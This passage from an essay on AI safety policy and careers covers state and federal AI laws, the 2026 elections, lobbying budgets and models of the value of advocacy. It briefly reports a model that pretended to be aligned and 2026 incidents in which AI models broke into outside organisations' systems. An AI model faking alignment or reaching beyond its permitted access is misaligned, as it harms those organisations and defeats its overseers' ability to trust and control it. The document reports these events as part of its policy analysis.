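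SB 53 wouldn't slow AI development by anywhere near the two months in Lifland's Plan C+, so the five-point cut in takeover risk that he credits to domestic regulation doesn't apply to it. Its supporters can say that California now has an office to receive reports and some practice in reading them, both of which a stricter law would need.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, was among those who lobbied for such rules. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Act was still being negotiated, and legislators would probably have added some rules after that even without the early lobbying. The lobbying may still have affected how the Act treats the most powerful models.

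The EU delayed parts of its AI Act in 2026, but its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models still began that August. Nobody knows yet how firmly officials will use them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, works with the EU's AI Office on ways to test models for harmful manipulation. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he calls it entirely plausible that the Act will lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that plainly break it. He points to the EU's Digital Services Act for social media, which has brought barely any strong enforcement. He also admits that the Commission has some reason to be careful, since companies threatened with penalties may cooperate less.

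Someone who wants to affect EU policy now might therefore do more good by working at the AI Office, or by checking what companies submit to it, than by campaigning for another law. Technical people can also do this work. Segerie wants researchers to audit the danger thresholds that companies publish, and to work out what the AI Office should demand from companies first.

### The fight over federal preemption

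Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz promoted a provision that would have kept some federal money from states that regulated AI heavily. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Supporters then hoped to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up that plan in December, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports.

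On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An order is weaker than a statute because only Congress can preempt state laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) points out. A year later Congress still had not passed a statute preempting them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's main attempts to override state laws up to late November as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement.

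AI safety groups were among many opponents of preemption. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe objections to the order from governors and lawmakers of both parties, including Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the country's largest union federation and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed the new version that appeared in June 2026. With so many opponents, Congress might well have rejected preemption without any help from people worried about existential risk. The 99–1 vote is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because senators tend to join the winning side once the result is clear, and the final count can be lopsided even if the fight was close a week earlier.

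The value of these victories depends on what the states do with the power they kept, and a state can weaken its own AI law even if Congress doesn't override it. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law, mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a milder one before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

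The June 2026 version, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have to hire independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day violation could thus cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

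Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how quickly AI advances. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze. If Congress passed the freeze in 2027 and Kokotajlo's 2028 estimate for automated AI research was right, states could not respond with new rules for developers until 2030. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks states will never pass anything stronger than SB 53, has more reason to accept the federal audits.

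Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House on 23 July. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, after the elections, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

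The White House accord of September 2026 avoids this struggle because it is voluntary. Breaking it may embarrass a company but is not illegal.

### The elections of 2026

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and some donor details come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

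| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | stricter regulation | light federal regulation |
| Main donors | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others | investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it, so the last row doesn't show that the industry's money worked better. Some of its candidates may not support its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

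The best-known contest was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, much of it late and in reaction to those attacks. With most of the votes counted, he had lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

The money may not have decided the race. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the state's governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race, and 31% the day before the vote. His chances rose while both sides were spending. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous, or they may have hurt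 him while something else helped him more, and we can't tell which from a single race.

Leading the Future's success in that race led so many OpenAI employees to object that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. That is more than the safety groups spent on the whole Bores campaign.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Super PACs for and against AI regulation had little to do with this, since both sides had mostly withdrawn by then. According to an analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Public First did help elect two people with unusual experience to the House: Wiener, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

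Even so, the new Congress will find it hard to pass a strong law. The Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Those who want no law need to win at only one of these stages, so each dollar of Super PAC money probably helps them more than it helps those who want one.

Public opinion partly favours the advocates. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won in states such as Texas and Ohio by appealing to unease about data centres.

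People who vote against a data centre are often worried about their electricity bills. Pollsters also get very different answers depending on whether they mention AI. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, about 1% named AI. A legislator who wants to please these voters can restrict data centres or protect children from chatbots without ever addressing the risk of an AI takeover.

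### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Segerie believes that too few powerful people understand the danger, and that changing this matters more than any further research. He describes four levels of engagement among policymakers. At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk. At Level 2, they are actively working to reduce it, and at Level 3, they keep going even when doing so requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. At least a third of those he has met at international forums were not yet at Level 0.

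The US Congress is further along. By mid-2026, about 40 of its members (7%), from both parties, had publicly discussed loss of control or AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Segerie puts their statements at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3.

He also writes that the number has grown from a handful in early 2023 and doubles about every 5.5 months, but these figures are inconsistent. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, which over about 40 months is one every 13 months. Even starting from a single member, it would be one every seven or eight months. The 5.5-month figure may describe only a recent period of faster growth.

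His best example of successful advocacy is from Canada. Samuel Buteau, the only person working there for the campaign group ControlAI, approached members of parliament. A cross-party group of them signed a public statement about the risk, and parliament held a series of hearings on superintelligence. Few other people in Canada were trying to arrange hearings, so Buteau probably made a large difference to whether they happened. Their effect on existential risk is less clear, because hearings don't create laws and the leading AI companies are in other countries.

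Segerie runs an organisation that does the kind of work he recommends, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. Some of his evidence is also weaker than it first appears. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model check every submission, and it found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow, but replied that only about nine submissions discussed the danger in truly existential terms. Policymakers and campaigners do seem to neglect the subject, though the extent depends on what counts as discussing it.

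One of his examples may count against him. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon. Experts have recommended this for years, and the Trump administration's own AI plan mentions it. Officials had therefore heard of the problem and accepted a solution, but no law requires screening. Someone still has to draft the rule, find time for it in the legislature and overcome objections, and people who specialise in these tasks may be scarcer than people who can explain the risk.

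Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify* and now works at OpenAI, has suggested another problem with the ladder, which is that many officials outside the United States have heard about AGI and dismiss the idea as American imperialism. Segerie answers that this is a reason to send them advocates with no ties to American companies. He may be right, but if many officials already dismiss the idea, a first conversation will often achieve less than he hopes.

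### Whether to wait for a frightening incident

Segerie thinks the strongest objection to his argument may be that advocates could save a lot of effort by waiting for a disaster. Most of the rules that make flying safe came after crashes, and nuclear regulation became stricter after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. He answers by drawing on the campaigner Holly Elmore, who thinks that an incident changes minds only if people already believe such an event would prove AI dangerous, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Safety researchers once expected the discovery of a deceptive model to stop AI development, but when Anthropic published evidence that a model had pretended to be aligned, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted.

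Two episodes in 2026 allow a rough test. In the spring, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at finding security flaws. The Trump administration had spent the winter attacking state AI laws. By early May it was considering a rule requiring government clearance before some models are released, and a federal centre had begun signing voluntary testing agreements with developers, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Segerie concedes that Mythos may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risks than all the advocacy groups combined. He adds that the officials he met did not then start worrying about loss of control, and that several asked him whether it was all just hype.

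The July break-ins were closer to what safety researchers had been predicting. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face came to light, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) criticised people for treating OpenAI's incident as a mistake to learn from that required no new laws. The FRONTIER Act came out the same week, but the break-ins did not produce it. The June draft already required safety plans and audits, and its definition of catastrophic risk included cyberattacks and harmful actions by AI without meaningful human oversight.

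OpenAI changed its position within weeks. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, and to better protect their own systems against their models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* adds that the company hoped state laws would become the model for a national standard. A company that expects regulation anyway has an interest in helping to write it, so the request may not mean that OpenAI would accept rules stricter than those it proposed.

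Congress moved more slowly, and by early December it had still not passed a comprehensive law. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is supposed to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act expanded incident reporting and added audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The intervening election probably did more than the break-ins to change how the bill treated state laws.

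Five months is too short to judge a response that could take years. So far, the incidents have drawn politicians' attention quickly and changed what at least one company would support. The text of the main bill came from people who had started earlier. Whittlestone recommends this kind of preparation in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, including drafting rules that have no chance now but might pass after an incident. She suggests that in the meantime advocates can propose measures governments want for other reasons, such as plans for responding to a large cyberattack.

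This is a reason for someone choosing a career not to wait for the next incident before entering policy. A person who enters afterward will still be learning how a committee works while others are giving it finished drafts. Technical people can also do useful policy work before an incident. For example, they could have pointed out that SB 53's definition of an incident would not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

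### What studies of advocacy have found

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists carried out one of the largest studies of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They randomly selected 98 issues that organisations were lobbying the US government about, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, the change was often large. The side with more money did not win much more often, partly because rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, and partly because existing rules already suited those who had long been powerful.

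The finding about money is encouraging for advocates of AI regulation, since the industry can outspend them on lobbying. But most campaigns to change a policy made no progress in four years, and on some estimates AI companies will have automated their research sooner than that. AI policy may change faster, because the technology alarms voters and few existing laws stand in the way. Still, the study gives no reason to expect an ordinary campaign to succeed on a short deadline.

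Policies that pass tend to last. In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff examined more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900, comparing those that barely passed with those that barely failed. The two groups should have been about equally popular at the time, so later differences between them are probably due to the outcome of the vote. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Voters and politicians seem to lose interest in an issue after it has been decided.

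If AI laws behave the same way, an advocate who tips a close vote may affect the rules for as long as they matter, whether the law is good or bad. But AI laws may be less durable than most. The industry will not lose interest, Colorado replaced its law after two years, and a threshold of 10^26 operations could soon cover the wrong models even if nobody repeals it.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether deep canvassing changes people's minds. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long conversation with a voter on the doorstep, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. In three field experiments published in 2020, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of public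 opinion to about the 53rd. One of the experiments also tested conversations that used only arguments, and these had no effect.

Segerie cites the 0.08 figure to argue that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, so advocates must keep coming back, and officials must hear the same message from several independent people. The experiments support the claim about a single meeting better than the case for repetition, because they did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Officials may also differ from voters on the doorstep. Most people already have firm feelings about immigration, but a minister's adviser who has never thought about loss of control of AI might be easier to persuade, and persuading one adviser can change a bill.

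### Why it is hard to know who deserves the credit

Advocates usually work alongside others who want the same thing, so the effect of any one of them is hard to define, let alone measure. Suppose several groups try to persuade a committee chair to support a testing rule, and each independently has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of giving her a convincing reason. She might act after hearing one convincing reason, or only after two separate groups have each given her one.

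| Groups at work | Chance of success if one is enough | Chance of success if she needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 4 | 76% | 35% |
| 5 | 83% | 47% |

If one group is enough to persuade the chair, the fifth group raises the chance of success by only 7 percentage points. If she needs two, the first group achieves nothing by itself and the fifth adds 12 points. Segerie complains that funders treat a second group with the same message as a waste of money, a view that would be badly wrong if the chair needs two groups, though nearly right if one were enough.

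A donor who adds up the five groups' claims will misjudge the field's effect, even if every claim is honest. If the chair needs only one, each group could truthfully claim about 7 points, for a total of 36, which is less than half of what the groups achieved together. If she needs two, the claims would total 62 points, although the combined effect is only 47. Nobody outside the chair's office knows which case applies, so the donor can't tell whether the total is too low or too high.

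Policy groups tend to report their work selectively, advertising the laws that passed and saying little about the meetings that led nowhere. Thanks from legislators are weak evidence of influence, because legislators thank groups whether or not they made a difference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Segerie quotes, observes that many recent successes rest on years of barely visible work by several groups, whose separate testimony together looked like expert agreement. Better evidence is harder to fake, such as a clause that appeared in a group's memo before it appeared in the bill, or an opponent who complains about that group by name.

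The verdict also depends on when the campaign is judged. In October 2024, the campaign for SB 1047 looked like a damaging failure. A year later it had led to SB 53, the first state law on catastrophic AI risk, but in the summer of 2026 that law failed to cover a serious incident. If California now amends SB 53 along the lines OpenAI proposed, the 2024 campaign will look better again, although the hacking of a company and OpenAI's change of position will also have contributed.

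## Count the people and money already on each side

Neglectedness is the easiest factor to quantify, because it can be measured by counting staff and adding up grants. In 2025, technical safety research had somewhat more people than all AI policy work combined, and several times as many as policy advocacy. Advocacy also received a much smaller share of the money. These figures are rough, though, and one comparison of lobbying budgets exaggerates the gap.

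### How many people do each kind of work

The most detailed public list of AI safety organisations dates from September 2025. Its compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The list has 68 active technical organisations with about 620 staff and 45 non-technical ones with about 490. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, gives growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for policy staff.

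The same compiler had estimated that the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical people in 2022, so on those figures policy work grew fivefold in three years. Growth of 30% a year would have only a little more than doubled it, which suggests the 2022 figure for policy was too low. Either way, policy is catching up, and Brundage's 2017 argument that it was the more neglected field is now much weaker.

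The list overcounts some groups and undercounts or omits others. It includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a staff member counts about 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers thinks maybe a quarter of its work is relevant to governing transformative AI. The list also omits most academics who study AI safety outside safety organisations, and many Chinese groups.

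The list may omit more people from company teams than from anywhere else. It includes only 90 safety researchers across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people at AI companies work on safety. Her total was 373, or 3.4% of staff, according to Mentat, a website that examined her figures. Replacing 90 with 373 would raise the technical total to about 900. But Olson didn't define "safety", so her total may include policy staff and content moderators.

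The 490 people on the policy side do very different jobs. Only 79 work for organisations that the list labels as advocacy groups. Another 85 work for the EU's AI Office and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and most of the rest work for think tanks and research centres.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, counted individuals instead. In 2025 he used websites and LinkedIn profiles to divide the staff of each relevant organisation between research and advocacy. In US AI governance, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites this ratio as one reason to concentrate on advocacy.

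Green-Lowe left out government staff, most professors, people who recruit or train others, and the ten people at his own organisation, which was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also tried allowing for researchers who do some advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates, the ratio falls to about 2.8. He didn't publish his list, partly because some organisations prefer not to look like AI safety groups, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. He was also arguing for more money for work like his own.

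| Who is counted | Full-time equivalents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | about 620, or about 900 with Olson's company figure | worldwide |
| Everyone in policy and other non-technical work | about 490 | worldwide |
| Staff of groups labelled as advocacy | 79 | worldwide |
| Policy researchers (Green-Lowe) | 202.5 | United States |
| Policy advocates (Green-Lowe) | 55.75 | United States |

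Apart from Olson's figure, all of these numbers are more than a year old, and the field changes fast. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Competition for junior research jobs is likely to be severe, and many of these people will not find one.

### Grants and company budgets

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That is already out of date. In 2025 just four organisations received about $132 million between them, mostly from Coefficient Giving:

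- MATS, a fellowship that trains researchers, got nearly $40 million.
- Redwood Research got $36.6 million.
- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got more than $30 million.
- BlueDot Impact, which trains people to enter the field, got $25.6 million.

Some of these grants probably cover several years. None of the four organisations mainly does policy advocacy.

Policy work gets less money than technical safety research, but estimates of the gap are poor. One donor searched for the word "policy" in the 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 and found three policy grants. The search missed five others of over $1 million each that a reader pointed out, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to a campaign on global catastrophic risks. Dickens reports quick estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research, but says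 he made no serious attempt to measure the split.

AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety research, but it may well exceed what philanthropists give. If each of Olson's 373 people costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing power (an invented figure), the companies spend about $187 million a year. This money matters less if companies mostly pay for research they would need anyway to sell their products, but it still funds some work that a new technical researcher might otherwise have done.

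### What the lobbying reports show

A 2026 appeal to donors said that the AI industry had spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group had spent $310,000. That would be a ratio of more than 300 to 1. But the spending reports that lobbyists in Washington must file show that both figures are somewhat misleading.

The larger figure, about $105 million, appears to be the combined lobbying spending of 11 big technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives totals for five companies in 2025: $26.3 million for Meta, $17.9 million for Amazon, $13.1 million for Alphabet, $9.4 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia. But these totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including taxes, privacy and competition law. Nobody can reliably separate out the AI share, because each quarterly lobbying report gives a single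 amount for all the subjects it lists.

Other estimates of AI lobbying have similar problems. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $123 million at an annual rate. This figure excludes what companies spend on their own lobbyists, but probably includes clients who care about AI in hospitals or banks and have no view on catastrophic risk. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that health care, finance, insurance and property firms that lobbied on AI spent $503 million on lobbying in 2025, but these firms spend heavily on older concerns such as Medicare payments and banking rules. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of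 all federal lobbyists, but it includes anyone who mentioned AI in a single report.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent the $310,000, and at least one other group spent more. A filing by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), or ARI, reports $230,000 for a single quarter of 2024. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, put ARI's spending since April 2024 at $2.81 million in a 2026 article. That total may count some money twice, because groups with their own lobbyists include payments to outside firms in their reports. Subtracting the $980,000 that went to three such firms leaves $1.83 million, or roughly $1 million a year.

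Among the smaller groups, the Center for AI Policy spent $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and later closed. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists three lobbyists, who worked on bills about chip security and AI's effect on jobs.

With ARI included, safety groups probably spent around $1.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and the ratio is about 70 to 1. Including ARI is debatable, because it also lobbies on issues like consumer protection, and Legis1 places it midway between industry and the groups that warn of existential risk. Without ARI, the ratio goes back above 200 to 1.

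Not all company lobbying opposes the safety groups. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, again outspending OpenAI, and that its lobbying covered export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects. Anthropic's spending that quarter was probably more than the safety groups spent in all of 2025.

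As of late 2026, the political side has become much richer. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), over 50 times what safety groups spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Federal lobbying reports don't cover election spending by the group's three political action committees or lobbying in the states.

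### Why a newcomer usually adds more to a small field

People already in a field tend to take its best opportunities, so later arrivals achieve less. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field achieves about the same amount. Suppose each doubling lowers the risk by one percentage point (an invented figure). The 50 people who double a field of 50 then contribute an average of 0.02 points each, while the 500 who double a field of 500 contribute 0.002 each. More generally, if a field of *n* people achieves *k* × log₂(*n*), one more person adds about 1.44*k* ÷ *n*, which is inversely proportional to the number already there.

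If the rule held exactly and a doubling were worth the same in every field, a recruit to advocacy would do about 7.8 times as much good as a recruit to technical research (620 ÷ 79), but a recruit to policy work in general would do only about 1.3 times as much. Both figures come from the same list on the same day, and they differ only because the second counts think tanks and government offices as part of the field.

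Any kind of work looks neglected if you define it narrowly enough, so technical researchers can make the same argument. The list has only 11 people at organisations that specialise in AI control, which would make control research seven times as neglected as advocacy.

A sensible count includes everyone whose work could replace the newcomer's. Someone who plans to lobby in Washington can leave out an official who writes guidance for the AI Office in Brussels, because that official does little of the work a Washington lobbyist would do. A think tank researcher who briefs senators every month should be counted, at least in part. By this standard, the right number for a would-be advocate in Washington is probably somewhat above Green-Lowe's 56 and far below 490.

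The rule also assumes that a doubling achieves the same in every field, which may not be true. A field may be small because people tried it and failed, or because they could tell in advance that they would fail. When few officials thought about AI at all, a lobbyist who warned Congress about AI takeover would have been one of very few people doing so, but would probably have achieved very little.

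Dickens answers that advocacy is small for other reasons and is at least as tractable as research. Voters favour regulation, SB 1047 failed only because of a veto, and in his view researchers are far from solving alignment. He acknowledges that he has no background in policy, and a bill nearly becoming law in California is weak evidence about the chance of a treaty. Still, the state laws passed since then show that advocacy was not hopeless.

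The rule works worst when a field is tiny, because it implies that the first few people achieve an enormous amount. A lone advocate often achieves nothing, for example when a committee chair needs to hear from two groups and only one exists. Small research groups can have the same problem if they lack the computing power or colleagues to finish a project. In such cases, the second or third person may add more than the first.

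### How opponents' spending changes the value of advocacy

Industry lobbyists are mostly not doing work that safety advocates would otherwise do, and many are trying to undo that work, so the industry's lobbying budget doesn't directly measure how neglected safety advocacy is. Their opposition can make an additional safety advocate either more or less valuable.

As a simple model, suppose the chance of passing a safety bill equals the safety side's share of all the money spent for and against it. The safety side has $1 million, and a donor offers another $100,000.

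| Opponents' spending | Chance before the gift | Chance after the gift | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 80.0% | 81.5% | 1.5 points |
| $1 million | 50.0% | 52.4% | 2.4 points |
| $10 million | 9.1% | 9.9% | 0.8 points |
| $100 million | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |

The gift does the most good when the sides are evenly matched. The bill will probably pass anyway if its opponents have little money, and will probably fail anyway if they have a hundred times as much as its supporters. A donor using this model would be pessimistic about lobbying at 70 to 1.

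But the odds are almost certainly better than that. The companies' budgets cover many subjects, some companies want some of the same rules, and in Baumgartner's study the richer side did not win much more often. Safety groups have also had allies, and attempts at federal preemption failed in 2025 even though the industry vastly outspent safety groups that year. Heavy spending by opponents is also mildly encouraging, since companies would be unlikely to pay to fight rules they expected to have no effect.

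Opponents can also react to safety lobbying by spending more themselves. If every extra $1 million led the industry to spend another $5 million, much of the benefit would disappear. Technical researchers have less of this problem, since no company pays people to make alignment research fail.

### Why advocacy gets so little of the money

American tax law favours research over lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, or 501(c)(3), but the law limits how much a charity can lobby and forbids it to support candidates. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction.

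For example, someone with an income of $5 million might plan to give $1 million to a charity in 2026. They can't deduct the first $25,000 (0.5% of their income), but deducting the other $975,000 saves them 35% of it, or $341,250, in federal tax. The gift therefore costs them $658,750, which is also the most they could give to a lobbying group for the same cost, because that gift isn't deductible. To match the charity, each dollar given to the lobbying group must do about 1.5 times as much good, or somewhat more if the donor would also get a state deduction for the charity gift. The figures differ for gifts of shares.

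Larger institutions face tighter limits. A private foundation that funds a 501(c)(4) has to follow a special procedure to monitor the money, so most have funded charities instead. Most donor-advised funds, which hold money donors have already set aside for charity, can't fund 501(c)(4)s.

Tax explains only part of the gap. MIRI, PauseAI and Palisade Research all do advocacy as charities, and one writer on AI safety giving says they are also short of money, except perhaps MIRI. The writer's explanation is that most big funders don't like to support public warnings about existential risk. A grantmaker may worry about its reputation, especially if a group attacks particular companies or seems partisan. Coefficient Giving can legally fund political work, and gave ARI $3 million in August 2024. But in January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that Coefficient Giving had recently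 stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. Some funders also have a substantive objection to advocacy, which is that it could backfire.

Dickens suggests that briefing officials, giving demonstrations and organising the public can also seem less impressive than publishing papers. Most of the fellowships that bring people into the field train researchers, so their graduates tend to look for research jobs. People who have spent years learning to work alone on hard problems may also dislike jobs full of meetings with strangers. If people avoid advocacy mainly because of prestige and temperament, it is probably a better opportunity than its size suggests, because neither has much to do with how well advocacy works.

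### Whether policy research still needs people

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates is backwards, because research helps only through the advocates who use it. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but adding a sixth surveyor to a site with one builder gets hardly any more houses built. He would move as many academic researchers as possible into advocacy and have the rest study questions that advocates need answered.

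The comparison works only if each report, like a survey, is useful to only one site at a time. A good definition of a dangerous model can serve advocates in every state for years, so it might be worth paying several people to get it right even if only a few lobbyists ever use it. Central jobs also don't always need the most staff. Drug companies generally employ far more scientists than people to apply for drug approval, although no drug reaches patients without approval.

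Green-Lowe's ratio may have another problem. He complains that most of the research is abstract and never discusses a particular law. If he is right, only a fraction of the 202.5 researchers produce anything an advocate could show a legislator, and researchers who can do this are scarce, as advocates are. An advocate who wins over a senator but has no workable text to offer may lose the opportunity.

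Dickens prefers advocacy partly because research takes time. He writes that the field would ideally spend 10 to 20 years producing reports until experts agreed, but he expects transformative AI to arrive too soon for that. Yet several of the policy ideas he wants developed need research before anyone can advocate for them. He wants someone to work out what infrastructure a pause in AI development would require, which warning signs should trigger one, and how a law could define and ban AI that improves itself. Drafting a usable legal clause might take only months, so short timelines are a much weaker argument against this kind of research than against another general survey of the options.

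So someone with the technical knowledge to answer such questions may still do more good as a researcher than as an advocate. The ratio is a stronger argument against becoming another generalist who writes broadly about governance.

### What AI safety leaders wanted in 2026

In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. When asked which areas most deserved significantly more resources, each could choose up to three from a list of 14. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%.

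This somewhat supports policy work, though less than it may seem. The question asked about additional resources, so many respondents had presumably already considered how crowded each area was. Favoring advocacy further because it is small would count crowding twice.

Some respondents may also have been thinking of a different danger, that people will use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on preventing this. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. Alignment research does little to stop a would-be dictator, because an AI that does as it is told could help with seizing power. The ranking is therefore less relevant to someone who worries mainly about misaligned AI.

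The group was not a random sample of experts. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike, and that several widely read memos had urged them to give human takeover more priority. He guessed that their circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

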